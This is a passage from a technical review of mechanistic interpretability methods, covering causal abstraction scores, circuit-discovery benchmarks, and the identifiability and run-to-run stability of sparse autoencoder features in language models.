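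To train $Q$, researchers draw many pairs of inputs and use the high-level model to label each pair with the answer it predicts after the swap. If $y_{\text{cf},i}$ is that label for pair $i$, and $y_{\text{inv},i}$ is the network's output distribution after the swap, training minimises

$$\ell_Q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(-y_{\text{cf},i}\cdot\log y_{\text{inv},i}\big)$$

The network's weights stay frozen, so training changes only the choice of subspace. Ordinary DAS requires the researcher to set the subspace's number of dimensions in advance. Wu and colleagues introduced a version that also learns this number, and in successful runs each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the activation's dimensions.

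The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two models agree:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\tau(y_{\text{cf},i})=\tau(y_{\text{inv},i})\big]$$

The function $\tau$ turns an output distribution into an answer, such as the token Yes. When the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so the measure reduces to ordinary agreement between the two models' answers.

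### What a score of 0.9 means

A score of 0.9 means that 90% of the tested swaps produced the answer the high-level model predicted. The score doesn't measure how much of the network's computation the high-level model accounts for, or how well it would predict answers on other kinds of prompt.

The score also needs a baseline, because many swaps should not change the answer. For instance, if the item costs more than the upper bound, the answer is No regardless of the lower-bound comparison. If half the pairs in a test called for no change, a subspace with no influence on the output would score 0.5. A subspace that scored 0.9 and got every no-change pair right would have produced the predicted change in only 80% of the other pairs. Using a random subspace, Wu and colleagues measured a baseline of about 0.5 for the two models with boundary comparisons and about 0.6 for the midpoint and whole-range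 models. The scores of 0.70 and 0.72 for the midpoint and whole-range models are therefore only about 0.1 above their baseline.

Because DAS searches for the subspace that best fits the high-level model, it can find a good fit by chance. Wu and colleagues tested for this by applying DAS to a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The best subspace scored 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). The score fell to zero when they changed the prompts, whereas the alignments in Alpaca survived similar changes. This is good evidence that the structure DAS found in Alpaca came from training.

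The network's mistakes usually limit the score, because the high-level model makes none. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the best score for the two-comparison model was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca used the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly missed the right output. A high-level model that also reproduced the errors could score higher.

Wu and colleagues say that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. This holds for the linear subspaces that DAS uses, but unrestricted nonlinear alignments can fit nearly any high-level model, so a perfect score with them can be almost meaningless. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the variable may be absent, or the network may store it nonlinearly or in a place that nobody searched.

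Finally, the score is an average. Geiger and colleagues treat it as one case of a more general measure, for which the researcher chooses how to compare outputs, which interventions to sample and how to summarise the results. The researcher could use the worst case instead of the mean, and Geiger and colleagues note that safety might require a perfectly faithful explanation on some inputs. They give an example of perfect agreement in a tiny network, with weights set by hand, that decides whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation, equal or unequal. With three shapes there are only 81 inputs, so a program can check all 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, whereas a language model has too many possible swaps to check them all.

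### Patching, mediation and circuits in the same terms

Several other methods fit into this framework, mostly as tests of simpler high-level models. Researchers use "activation patching" loosely to mean replacing an activation with almost anything, including zeros, an average, random noise or a value from another input. Geiger and colleagues use "interchange intervention" only when the value comes from another input.

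As an example of causal mediation analysis, suppose that lowering an item's price in the prompt from 7.50 to 5.00 raises a network's score for Yes by 4 points. This is the total effect. If we keep the price at 7.50 but copy in one activation from the run at 5.00, the score rises by 3, which is the indirect effect through that activation. The matching high-level model is a chain from input to mediator to output. If the indirect effect always equals the total effect, the input has no other route to the output. The analysis shows where the information travels but not what it is.

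Researchers in circuit discovery claim that a small set of components and connections, called a circuit, can carry out a behaviour by itself. They test this by ablating everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those activations with uninformative values or with values from another input. Geiger and colleagues represent this test with a high-level model that has an input, an output and a switch for whether the researcher has cut the connections outside the circuit. The claim holds if the behaviour is the same with the switch on. The high-level model has no variables for the steps of the computation, so a circuit can pass this test even if nobody understands how it works.

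Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a more detailed hypothesis by replacing activations with values from other inputs. Activations that should not matter get values from random inputs. An activation that supposedly holds a variable gets its value from a random input on which that variable is the same. In PriceTag, if the item is below the upper bound, we could replace the activation that supposedly holds this result with one from any other prompt whose item is also below the upper bound, and the answer should stay the same. Geiger and colleagues point out that the method never intervenes on the high-level model. It therefore tests only which differences between inputs don't affect the network's output, while an interchange intervention also tests what happens when a variable changes.

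If an interchange analysis succeeds, researchers can steer the network through the variable, but successful steering does not imply that the network uses such a variable. Geiger and colleagues give the example of an activation that has the same value on every input. Adding a large vector to it might change the output, but swapping it between inputs would do nothing.

### Sufficient or necessary?

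A component is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when we ablate everything else. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when we ablate only that component. A component can be sufficient without being necessary if it is one of two copies of a mechanism, and necessary without being sufficient if it is one stage of a two-stage mechanism.

Alpaca's later layers seem to copy the results of its comparisons to the last token. If we erased the results from their original position after that, the answer might not change, and we could wrongly conclude that Alpaca doesn't use the comparisons. Erasing the results before they are copied would be a fairer test of whether the answer depends on them.

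An interchange intervention shows that changing a subspace is enough to change the output in the predicted way, given the rest of the base run. It doesn't show that the subspace could produce the behaviour without the rest of the network, or that the behaviour requires the subspace. Researchers also need to run ablations to support these stronger claims.

A component can hold the right value without the network using it. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) compared two small transformers that behaved identically and whose programs they knew in advance. One used a stored value in its later computation, while the other stored the same value but used a duplicate of it. Changing the stored value gave the intended result in all 64 tests on the first transformer and in none of the 64 on the second. The value could be read from the activations of both transformers, so reading it would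 not have shown which one used it.

### Comparing methods on one benchmark

For years, researchers usually tested their new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides common tasks with fixed pairs of inputs and a private test set. The networks range from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks include two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the network should complete with "Mary". Half of the benchmark tests methods for locating circuits, and the other half tests methods for locating variables.

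For circuits, a method ranks the network's connections by importance. The evaluation keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to the whole network, and replaces the other connections' values with ones from a second input that calls for a different answer. Let $m$ be how strongly the network favours one of the two answers over the other. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

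where $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the whole network's. Mueller and colleagues then compute two summaries over all circuit sizes $k$:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio and the circuit-model distance both test sufficiency. The ratio is higher when a circuit does the task better. The distance increases with any departure from the whole network's behaviour, so lower is better. The distance is the better measure for explaining the network, because the ratio can improve when a circuit leaves out components that make the network worse at the task.

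The best overall method was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection without patching them one at a time. The circuits it found were at a distance of 0.00 to 0.22 from the whole network, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Surprisingly, measuring the effects exactly, by patching each connection individually, did not always do better. On the sentence-completion task, the exact method's circuit had a distance of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because the exact method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing connections one by one can miss their joint effects.

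High faithfulness also does not guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues tested this on a network they had trained to contain a known circuit. They measured AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one outside it. The highest score was 0.81, and the method with the best overall faithfulness scored only 0.71.

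For variables, each method must find features that match a variable in a given high-level model, and is scored by interchange intervention accuracy. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 on three variables: the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, the country of a city, and the carried 1 in a sum. Each cell shows the average accuracy over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. The last two rows come from a later competition.

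| Method | Option's position | City's country | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |
| Select single dimensions | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Select sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| DAS | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step | not entered | 70 (79) | 53 (65) |
| DAS with a small neural network | 81 (94) | 70 (78) | not entered |

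DAS beat the other original methods, but it had the advantage of using the high-level model to construct its features, while the selection methods only use it to choose among existing ones. Comparing sparse autoencoders with single dimensions is fairer, and the autoencoders did no better. This is disappointing for a tool that is supposed to find more meaningful units than neurons. However, the result only covers variables that somebody had already named, and autoencoders may still be useful for suggesting new ones.

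A plausible explanation can fail a causal test, as the carried 1 in addition shows. In the benchmark's example, the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the network uses the school method, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. The results for Gemma-2, a 2-billion-parameter model, were at chance, and those for Llama-3.1 were only slightly better, even though Llama-3.1 answered 96% of the addition questions correctly. Llama-3.1 may have no carry variable, or it may store the carry in a form that these methods can't find.

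*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark and had no clear winner. Three teams entered methods for finding circuits. One averaged the importance scores from four methods, and on GPT-2's sentence completion it reached a circuit performance ratio of 2.43, slightly above the 2.30 for patching each connection exactly. This means that the circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the whole network did, so they describe it poorly. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its circuits usually had a very small distance from the network, but on Llama-3.1's multiple-choice questions the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best original method.

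To find variables, a single team added nonlinear steps to DAS. This helped a good deal with the country of a city but not at all with the carry, as the table shows. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method might learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and they call for more controls. The simpler of the two nonlinear methods did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring but does not settle whether the methods find the variable or compute it.

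### What people still do by hand

The most important manual step is the first, proposing the high-level model. Huang and colleagues note that researchers usually do this from their prior knowledge of the task. This is easy for PriceTag, because there are few sensible ways to check a price. It would be much harder for summarising a contract or refusing a dangerous question. Researchers also construct the pairs of inputs and decide where to search. In most of the benchmark's tasks, Mueller and colleagues tried every layer but only a few hand-picked token positions.

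*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of token and subspace. It trains a second transformer that takes a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the target network's activations on the two inputs. For example, if the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", the second transformer pairs the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris" and constructs a subspace for the country. The swap then makes the target network continue the base with "France". On a benchmark for separating the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and other things, the method achieved the best results to date with Llama 3 as the target. The benchmark score gives equal weight to changing the intended attribute and leaving the others unchanged.

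This removes a tedious search, but a person still has to supply the concept and the correct answer after each swap. The method also adds a powerful second transformer, which might score well without separating the attributes. For example, if it can detect which attribute the base prompt asks about, it could skip the swap whenever the answer should stay the same. Sun and colleagues discuss this kind of risk and restrict the method's design, training and evaluation to reduce it.

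*Latent Assembly* goes further and tries to discover the variables. In one task, the model picks the first or last record in a table and reads out one of four fields, which gives eight combinations. Chen and colleagues gave their procedure the model's activations for the eight cases without identifying which was which. The procedure tried all 840 ways of arranging them in a two-by-four grid and looked for the one in which changing the row had nearly the same effect on the activations in every column. For Qwen2.5-14B, the best arrangement left 3.5% of the variation unexplained, and the second-best left 16.5%. When the researchers revealed the labels, the rows and columns of the best arrangement matched the record and the field in all eight cases.

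An interchange intervention then tested what the network had stored after selecting a record. The source prompt asked for Alice's job, and the base prompt asked for Bob's city from a different table. When the stored value from the source run replaced the one in the base run, Qwen and Gemma-4-12B always gave Alice's city from the base prompt's table, and Llama-3.1 did so 83% of the time. The stored value must therefore point to a record, since a stored answer would have produced Alice's job.

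Chen and colleagues also found operations for loading, adding and comparing values in separate tasks, and chained them to solve a new sensor-calibration problem without fitting anything to it. The chain was right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a reference that used the network's own computation. When they changed an early value in the chain, the final answer changed accordingly in 99% of cases.

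These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on a single task. But people chose the structured tasks, and in the record task they also supplied the eight cases and the grid's two-by-four shape. The procedure found the right variables among 840 candidates that all had the right form. For an open-ended request, nobody knows how many variables to look for or what values they can take.

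## When can hidden concepts be recovered from activations?

If researchers can't name a model's variables in advance, they have to learn them from the activations. In CRL terms, the activations are $a=g(c)$, and the task is to recover the hidden concepts $c=(c_1,\dots,c_n)$ without knowing the mixing function $g$.

Usually several answers fit the same evidence equally well. Together they form an equivalence class. If $\hat c$ stands for the recovered concepts, the remaining ambiguity may be:

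- **Affine:** $\hat c=Mc+b$ for some invertible matrix $M$. Every recovered coordinate may blend all the concepts.
- **Blockwise:** blending happens only within groups. A city's latitude and longitude might blend with each other, but not with its population.
- **Permutation and scaling:** $\hat c=PDc$, where $P$ reorders the concepts and $D$ rescales each one. Every coordinate matches one concept, in an unknown order and unknown units.

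### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Suppose a model represents the sentiment $s$ and formality $f$ of a review in three dimensions, as $s\,(2,1,0)+f\,(0,1,0)$ plus noise. A review with $s=3$ and $f=1$ has the activation $(6,4,0.5)$, where the 0.5 is noise. An autoencoder that has learned the two directions reconstructs $(6,4,0)$, with a squared error of 0.25.

Now rotate the concept axes by 45 degrees:

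$$u=\frac{s+f}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{f-s}{\sqrt2}$$

The matching directions in activation space are $(1.41,1.41,0)$ for $u$ and $(-1.41,0,0)$ for $v$. The same review has $u=2.83$ and $v=-1.41$, which gives

$$2.83\,(1.41,1.41,0)-1.41\,(-1.41,0,0)=(6,4,0)$$

The error is again 0.25, and the two descriptions have equal errors on every other review. But each new axis mixes the two concepts. Raising $u$ by 1 raises sentiment and formality by 0.71 each, and raising $v$ by 1 makes the review more formal and less positive. A researcher who labelled $u$ "positive sentiment" and steered with it would also make the text more formal.

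Joshi and colleagues point out that if an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$ reconstruct the data, then for any invertible remixing $h$, the encoder $h^{-1}\circ r$ and the decoder $q\circ h$ reconstruct it equally well. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two pairs.

Requiring the recovered concepts to be statistically independent is not always enough to identify them. If sentiment and formality are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the same is true of $u$ and $v$. When the mixing is linear, this problem is specific to bell curves, and independent component analysis can separate concepts with other distributions. For unrestricted nonlinear mixing, Hyvärinen and Pajunen, and later Locatello and colleagues, proved that infinitely many sets of independent variables that thoroughly blend the true concepts fit the data exactly as well as the concepts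 themselves. One way to construct such a set is to stretch each concept until it follows a bell curve, rotate the axes, and undo the stretching. Both results assume unlabelled data and no further restrictions.

### What makes the answer unique

Pairs of inputs that differ in only a few concepts can help recover hidden concepts. The table shows how three changes to a review look in each set of coordinates.

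| Change to the review | Change in $(s,f)$ | Change in $(u,v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment rises by 2 | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| Formality rises by 2 | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Both rise by 2 | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) |

Suppose a method looks for a coordinate system in which each pair differs in as few coordinates as possible. If the data contain pairs that differ only in sentiment and pairs that differ only in formality, the method rejects the rotated axes without needing labels for which concept changed. But if sentiment and formality always rise together, the method prefers $u$ and treats "positive and formal" as a single concept. Joshi and colleagues give the same warning about data in which sentiment and topic always change together.

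Data from several environments can also determine the axes. Suppose sentiment and formality are independent with variance 1 in restaurant reviews, but sentiment has variance 4 in film reviews. The rotated axes $u$ and $v$ then have a correlation of −0.6 in the film reviews, so requiring independence in both environments excludes them. If both variances had grown by the same factor, $u$ and $v$ would still meet this requirement.

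Time order helps recover concepts when they persist to different degrees. If sentiment has a correlation of 0.9 from one sentence to the next and formality only 0.5, the current value of $u$ helps predict the next value of $v$, while sentiment and formality each depend only on their own past. *Understanding Language Models 2* (Song, 2026) describes a more general version in which concepts can influence each other across tokens and within a single token. Its conditions include a stable process and independent, non-Gaussian noise.

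Concepts are harder to recover when one causes another, because they are then no longer independent. For example, if anger makes customers write less formally, a method that requires independent coordinates relies on a false assumption. Researchers can remove this dependence by intervening, for instance by rewriting reviews in a formal style regardless of sentiment. They typically need to intervene on several concepts to recover both the concepts and the causal links between them.

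These theorems also assume that a true list of concepts exists, which is doubtful for a language model. Joshi and colleagues treat the "true" concepts as a way of specifying which distinctions a given kind of evidence can reveal. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. This reading is sensible, but under it a uniqueness theorem shows only that researchers with the same evidence and assumptions should arrive at the same coordinates. It doesn't show that the model computes with those coordinates.

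### What sparsity guarantees

Sparse autoencoders rely mainly on the assumption that each input involves only a few concepts. If most reviews were emotional or formal but not both, an emotional review with $s=3$ and $f=0$ would need one active coordinate on the original axes and two on the rotated ones. Choosing the axes that give the fewest active coordinates across reviews would recover the concepts.

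Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem that makes this precise. Let $A$ be a dictionary with $d$ entries, of which at most $k$ are active at once. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if no two different sparse lists produce the same activation:

$$Af=Af'\ \Rightarrow\ f=f'\qquad\text{for all } f,f' \text{ with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

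If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and both perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples, they are identical except for the order and scaling of their entries. This holds even when they have many more entries than the activations have dimensions.

The theorem's set contains $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples. For a dictionary with 16,384 entries and 64 active at once, that is more than $10^{360}$, so nobody can meet the condition. Far fewer may suffice in practice. Song and colleagues simulated data with 16 known features, three of them active at a time. The formula gives 940,800 examples, but they trained on only 50,000. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ largest entries for each activation and sets the others to zero, scored 0.97 out of 1 for matching the true features. A standard autoencoder, which penalizes active entries, scored 0.63.

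Other theorems relax different assumptions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allows small reconstruction errors and proves that two sufficiently trained autoencoders have nearly the same dictionaries and active entries. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full and unique recovery when features are so rare that an input almost never has more than one, but this condition is implausible for ordinary text.

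*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares dictionaries of different sizes. If each input has at most $K$ features, and every combination of $K$ features occurs in varied strengths, then any smaller dictionary that describes the inputs exactly must use at least $2K$ entries for some inputs. The paper's informal example is a person who often sees a tree by a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, this person needs a second word that cancels the sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better. But if two features always occur together in the data, nobody can separate them, just as with pairs of reviews in which both concepts always change.

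These theorems describe good solutions, but training may not find one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions under which a training run on part of the data must converge to the same features as a run on all of it. Both runs must use the same objective and have enough data, training must approach the optimum, and all optimal solutions must have the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) attributes disagreement between runs to the many local optima of the training objective.

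Good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens were only modestly worse at reconstructing activations than one trained on 500 million, yet only 2% of their features closely matched its features. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was almost as good as with 500 million, but still only 29% of features closely matched.

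### How often do two runs agree?

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features between the two runs and counted a match as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular) in both the encoder and the decoder. The runs shared 42% of features for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times as large.

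Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some features without a close match still had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss features that a researcher would want to know about.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They measured the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching $\pi$ between two dictionaries:

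$$\frac1d\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big|\cos(a_i,a'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M scored 0.80 on average. This is consistent with the 42%, because many features can lack a close match even when the average is high. The dictionary was also half the size, which tends to raise agreement, and the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Scores ranged from 0.51 for the rarest group of features to 0.96 for the most common.

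In the main experiment of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. The table compares types of autoencoder with the same dictionary size. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

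| Autoencoder | Active entries | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 5% | 86% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% | 89% |
| Standard, with penalty | 91 | 76% | 0.6% | 86% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 60% | 4% | 90% |

The standard autoencoder was the most stable, but it needed 91 active entries to explain as much variance as TopK did with 32. Paulo and Belrose also found standard autoencoders more stable, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent in both their simulation and their language-model tests. The results may differ because the studies used different training settings or measured agreement differently. The spark theorem does not show which type is more reproducible in practice.

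More training reduces the instability but does not remove it. In the main GPT-2 setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The sparsity assumption also has to be reasonable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders on Pythia-70m for each of three values of $k$. About 64% of features were stable with $k=64$, 56% with $k=128$, and only 3% with $k=256$. The model's activations have 512 dimensions, so 256 is the largest $k$ for which the spark condition can hold. Most features with $k=256$ were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

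Lim and colleagues also found a less compute-intensive way to identify stable features. They used six statistics from a single run to predict which features would reappear, with an AUC-ROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 from frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its neighbours. Features with closer neighbours were more likely to reappear, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to be the most reproducible.

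Most of these comparisons use the same training data in the same order, which probably makes the runs agree more than they otherwise would. Shared starting weights can also inflate agreement, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of one proposed design, the archetypal autoencoder, to them. Peng and colleagues ran a harder test on two text-embedding models by training autoencoders on different kinds of data. Pairs of runs shared 26% to 59% of their features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries also had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. These results are good evidence that many common features are not accidents of a single run.

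Agreement between runs can be low even when the learned features are accurate. In one simulation, Song and colleagues gave the autoencoder 160 entries for 80 true features. The learned features matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because several entries could represent the same feature and different runs used different ones.

Runs may also recover the same subspace but divide it differently, which is blockwise recovery. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly, while any one feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The runs still tended to recover the same plane.

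The unstable features of GPT-2 show a similar pattern, since the subspace they span in one run closely approximates the one they span in another. However, this subspace has an effective dimension of over 450, about 60% of the 768-dimensional activation space, so knowing that a feature lies in it doesn't narrow down the feature's direction much. The unstable features also matter less individually, since removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

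Like a probe, an autoencoder can pick up information that the model does not use. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on small transformers that generate artificial languages. One feature was active only on adjectives. Holding it at a range of high and low values had essentially no effect on how many adjectives the transformer produced.

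### How much ambiguity can each use tolerate?

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers require only as much uniqueness as a task needs. For binary classification, they consider affine ambiguity acceptable because a linear classifier can undo the blending. In the review example, $0.71u-0.71v$ recovers the sentiment exactly, so a classifier trained on the rotated coordinates does as well as one trained on the originals.

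For steering, they suggest that blockwise recovery may be enough, since related concepts can share a subspace. But if a block contains both sentiment and formality, a researcher still needs labelled examples to find a direction that changes sentiment alone. Most of that work would remain if the block were as large as GPT-2's unstable region.

Editing a single fact requires recovery up to permutation and scaling. To change the capital a model associates with one country, an editor needs a coordinate that represents only that fact, or the edit will change other facts too. But a single fact rarely appears in ordinary text, and rare features are the least consistent across separate runs.

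These requirements are a proposal, and Joshi and colleagues leave open how much ambiguity reliable steering and editing can tolerate in practice. To find out, researchers would have to compare how well steering and editing each work on representations with different degrees of ambiguity.

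## What have identifiable methods found in language models?

Several research groups have built methods for language models around uniqueness theorems. Each method comes with a proof that, if a particular assumption about how concepts shape activations or behaviour holds, its best solution recovers the concepts up to order and scaling. The methods do very well on artificial data that satisfy the assumptions, but the evidence from real models is more limited.

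To recover every hidden variable, early CRL theorems typically required a researcher to intervene on each one, which nobody can do for everything a language model represents. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues relaxed the goal to recovering only the concepts a researcher cares about. They proved that $n$ such concepts require only $n+2$ suitably different datasets under mild assumptions. For 10 concepts among 1,000 hidden variables, that means 12 datasets instead of about 1,000. They tested the idea on synthetic data, on CLIP (a model that relates images to text) and on language models, which they tried to make more truthful.

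Somebody still has to choose the concepts and collect data selected for them. The methods that followed try to do without this supervision.

### Learning from what changes between two texts

A dataset might pair the phrase "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes three concepts but keeps the shape and the object the same. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on the differences between the activations for such pairs, without labels for which concepts changed (*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*).

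The method assumes that activations are linear in the concepts, $a=Ac$. Let $V$ be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair. When we subtract one activation from the other, all the other concepts cancel:

$$\delta^a=\tilde a-a=A(\tilde c-c)=A_V\,\delta_V$$

Here $\delta_V$ lists the changes, and $A_V$ keeps only the columns of $A$ for concepts in $V$. The subtraction helps because a model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, and then no linear encoder can recover them all. After the subtraction, it is enough that $V$ has no more concepts than there are dimensions. Joshi and colleagues suggest Wikipedia sentences as an easy source of pairs. But two sentences picked at random differ in so many ways that $V$ could contain nearly every concept, which would remove the advantage.

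The encoder $r$ and the decoder $q$ solve

$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^a-q(r(\delta^a))\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\delta^a)\|_0\le\beta$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries. The limit $\beta$ is what separates the concepts. In one of the datasets, a third of the word pairs change only gender, a third change only language and a third change both. On the true axes, the average number of changes is $(1+1+2)/3$, or about 1.33. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, every single change shows up in two coordinates, and a joint change in at least one. The average is then at least $(2+2+1)/3$, or about 1.67, so setting $\beta$ to 1.33 rules out the rotated axes.

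The theorem requires $\beta$ to equal the true average number of changes, and the encoder to have exactly one output per concept in $V$. For each concept, the pairs that do not change it must together change all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, which is doubtful for a binary concept such as gender. The count of non-zero entries is not differentiable, so training instead limits the sum of their absolute values, which the proof does not cover.

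The main experiments used the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient, which matches two sets of coordinates as closely as possible and averages the correlations between the matched pairs. It equals 1 if the two sets agree up to order and scaling. Because they had no true concepts to compare against, they compared runs that began from different random weights. The baseline was the same autoencoder without the sparsity limit. They repeated the test after multiplying the activations by a dense matrix, which blends the concepts further.

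| Dataset | Concepts that vary | Sparse shift | Baseline | Sparse shift, extra blending | Baseline, extra blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine to feminine | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Gender and language | 2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| English to French or German | 2 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Shape, colour and object | 135 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| False to true answers (TruthfulQA) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

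The row with 135 concepts is the most impressive. Its phrases, such as "purple toroidal shoe", have three attributes with ten possible values each. That gives 45 contrasts per attribute and 135 in total, and a pair of phrases differs in at most three of them. The rows with one concept provide little evidence about separating concepts, since there is no other concept to blend with.

All these scores measure agreement between runs, and two runs can agree on the wrong answer. The researchers also chose the training settings by how well runs agreed, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated. To check the results against known concepts, they generated artificial data with 3, 4 and 10 concepts. The sparse method scored at least 0.99 on all three, and the baseline scored between 0.77 and 0.87. This confirms that the training procedure finds the solution the theorem describes, at least when the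 data are linear and varied in the required way.

Results on a Pythia model were more mixed. For gender, the method scored 0.73, while four ordinary sparse autoencoders scored 0.67 to 0.72. Its lead over most of them was clearer when the dataset mixed translations into French and German. For sycophancy it scored 0.43, no better than the ordinary autoencoders, whereas a linear probe scored 0.98. For refusal it scored 0.48 and the probe 0.57. Sycophancy and refusal are closer to what people want to control in practice than the gender of a noun, so I give the results on them more weight than the near-perfect ones on word pairs.

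Another weakness is that the method relies on the number of varying concepts, which nobody knows outside an experiment. When the autoencoder had more outputs than there were varying concepts, agreement between runs on the word-pair datasets fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76. Surprisingly, the directions from these larger autoencoders worked better for steering.

Joshi and colleagues tested steering by adding a learned direction to a text's activation and measuring the result's cosine similarity to the activation for the same text with only that concept changed. In an out-of-distribution test, an English-to-French direction learned from words for household objects carried over to words for professions, and the sparse method outperformed the baselines. This is encouraging, but the shift from household objects to professions is mild, and a steered activation can be close to its target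 without leading the model to produce the right text.

The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B along a gender direction learned from biographies, and some of the generated text is available. The physicist was male in all three unsteered continuations of the prompt "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to". At strength 1, the physicist was a woman in one of three continuations, and at strength 2 in all three. But one steered sentence read, ungrammatically, "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to her latest scientific breakthrough". The vector seems to have pushed the model towards the word "her" whether or not it fitted. At strength 5, one continuation switched into Japanese. So steering changed more than the physicist's gender, at least at strengths high enough to change gender reliably.

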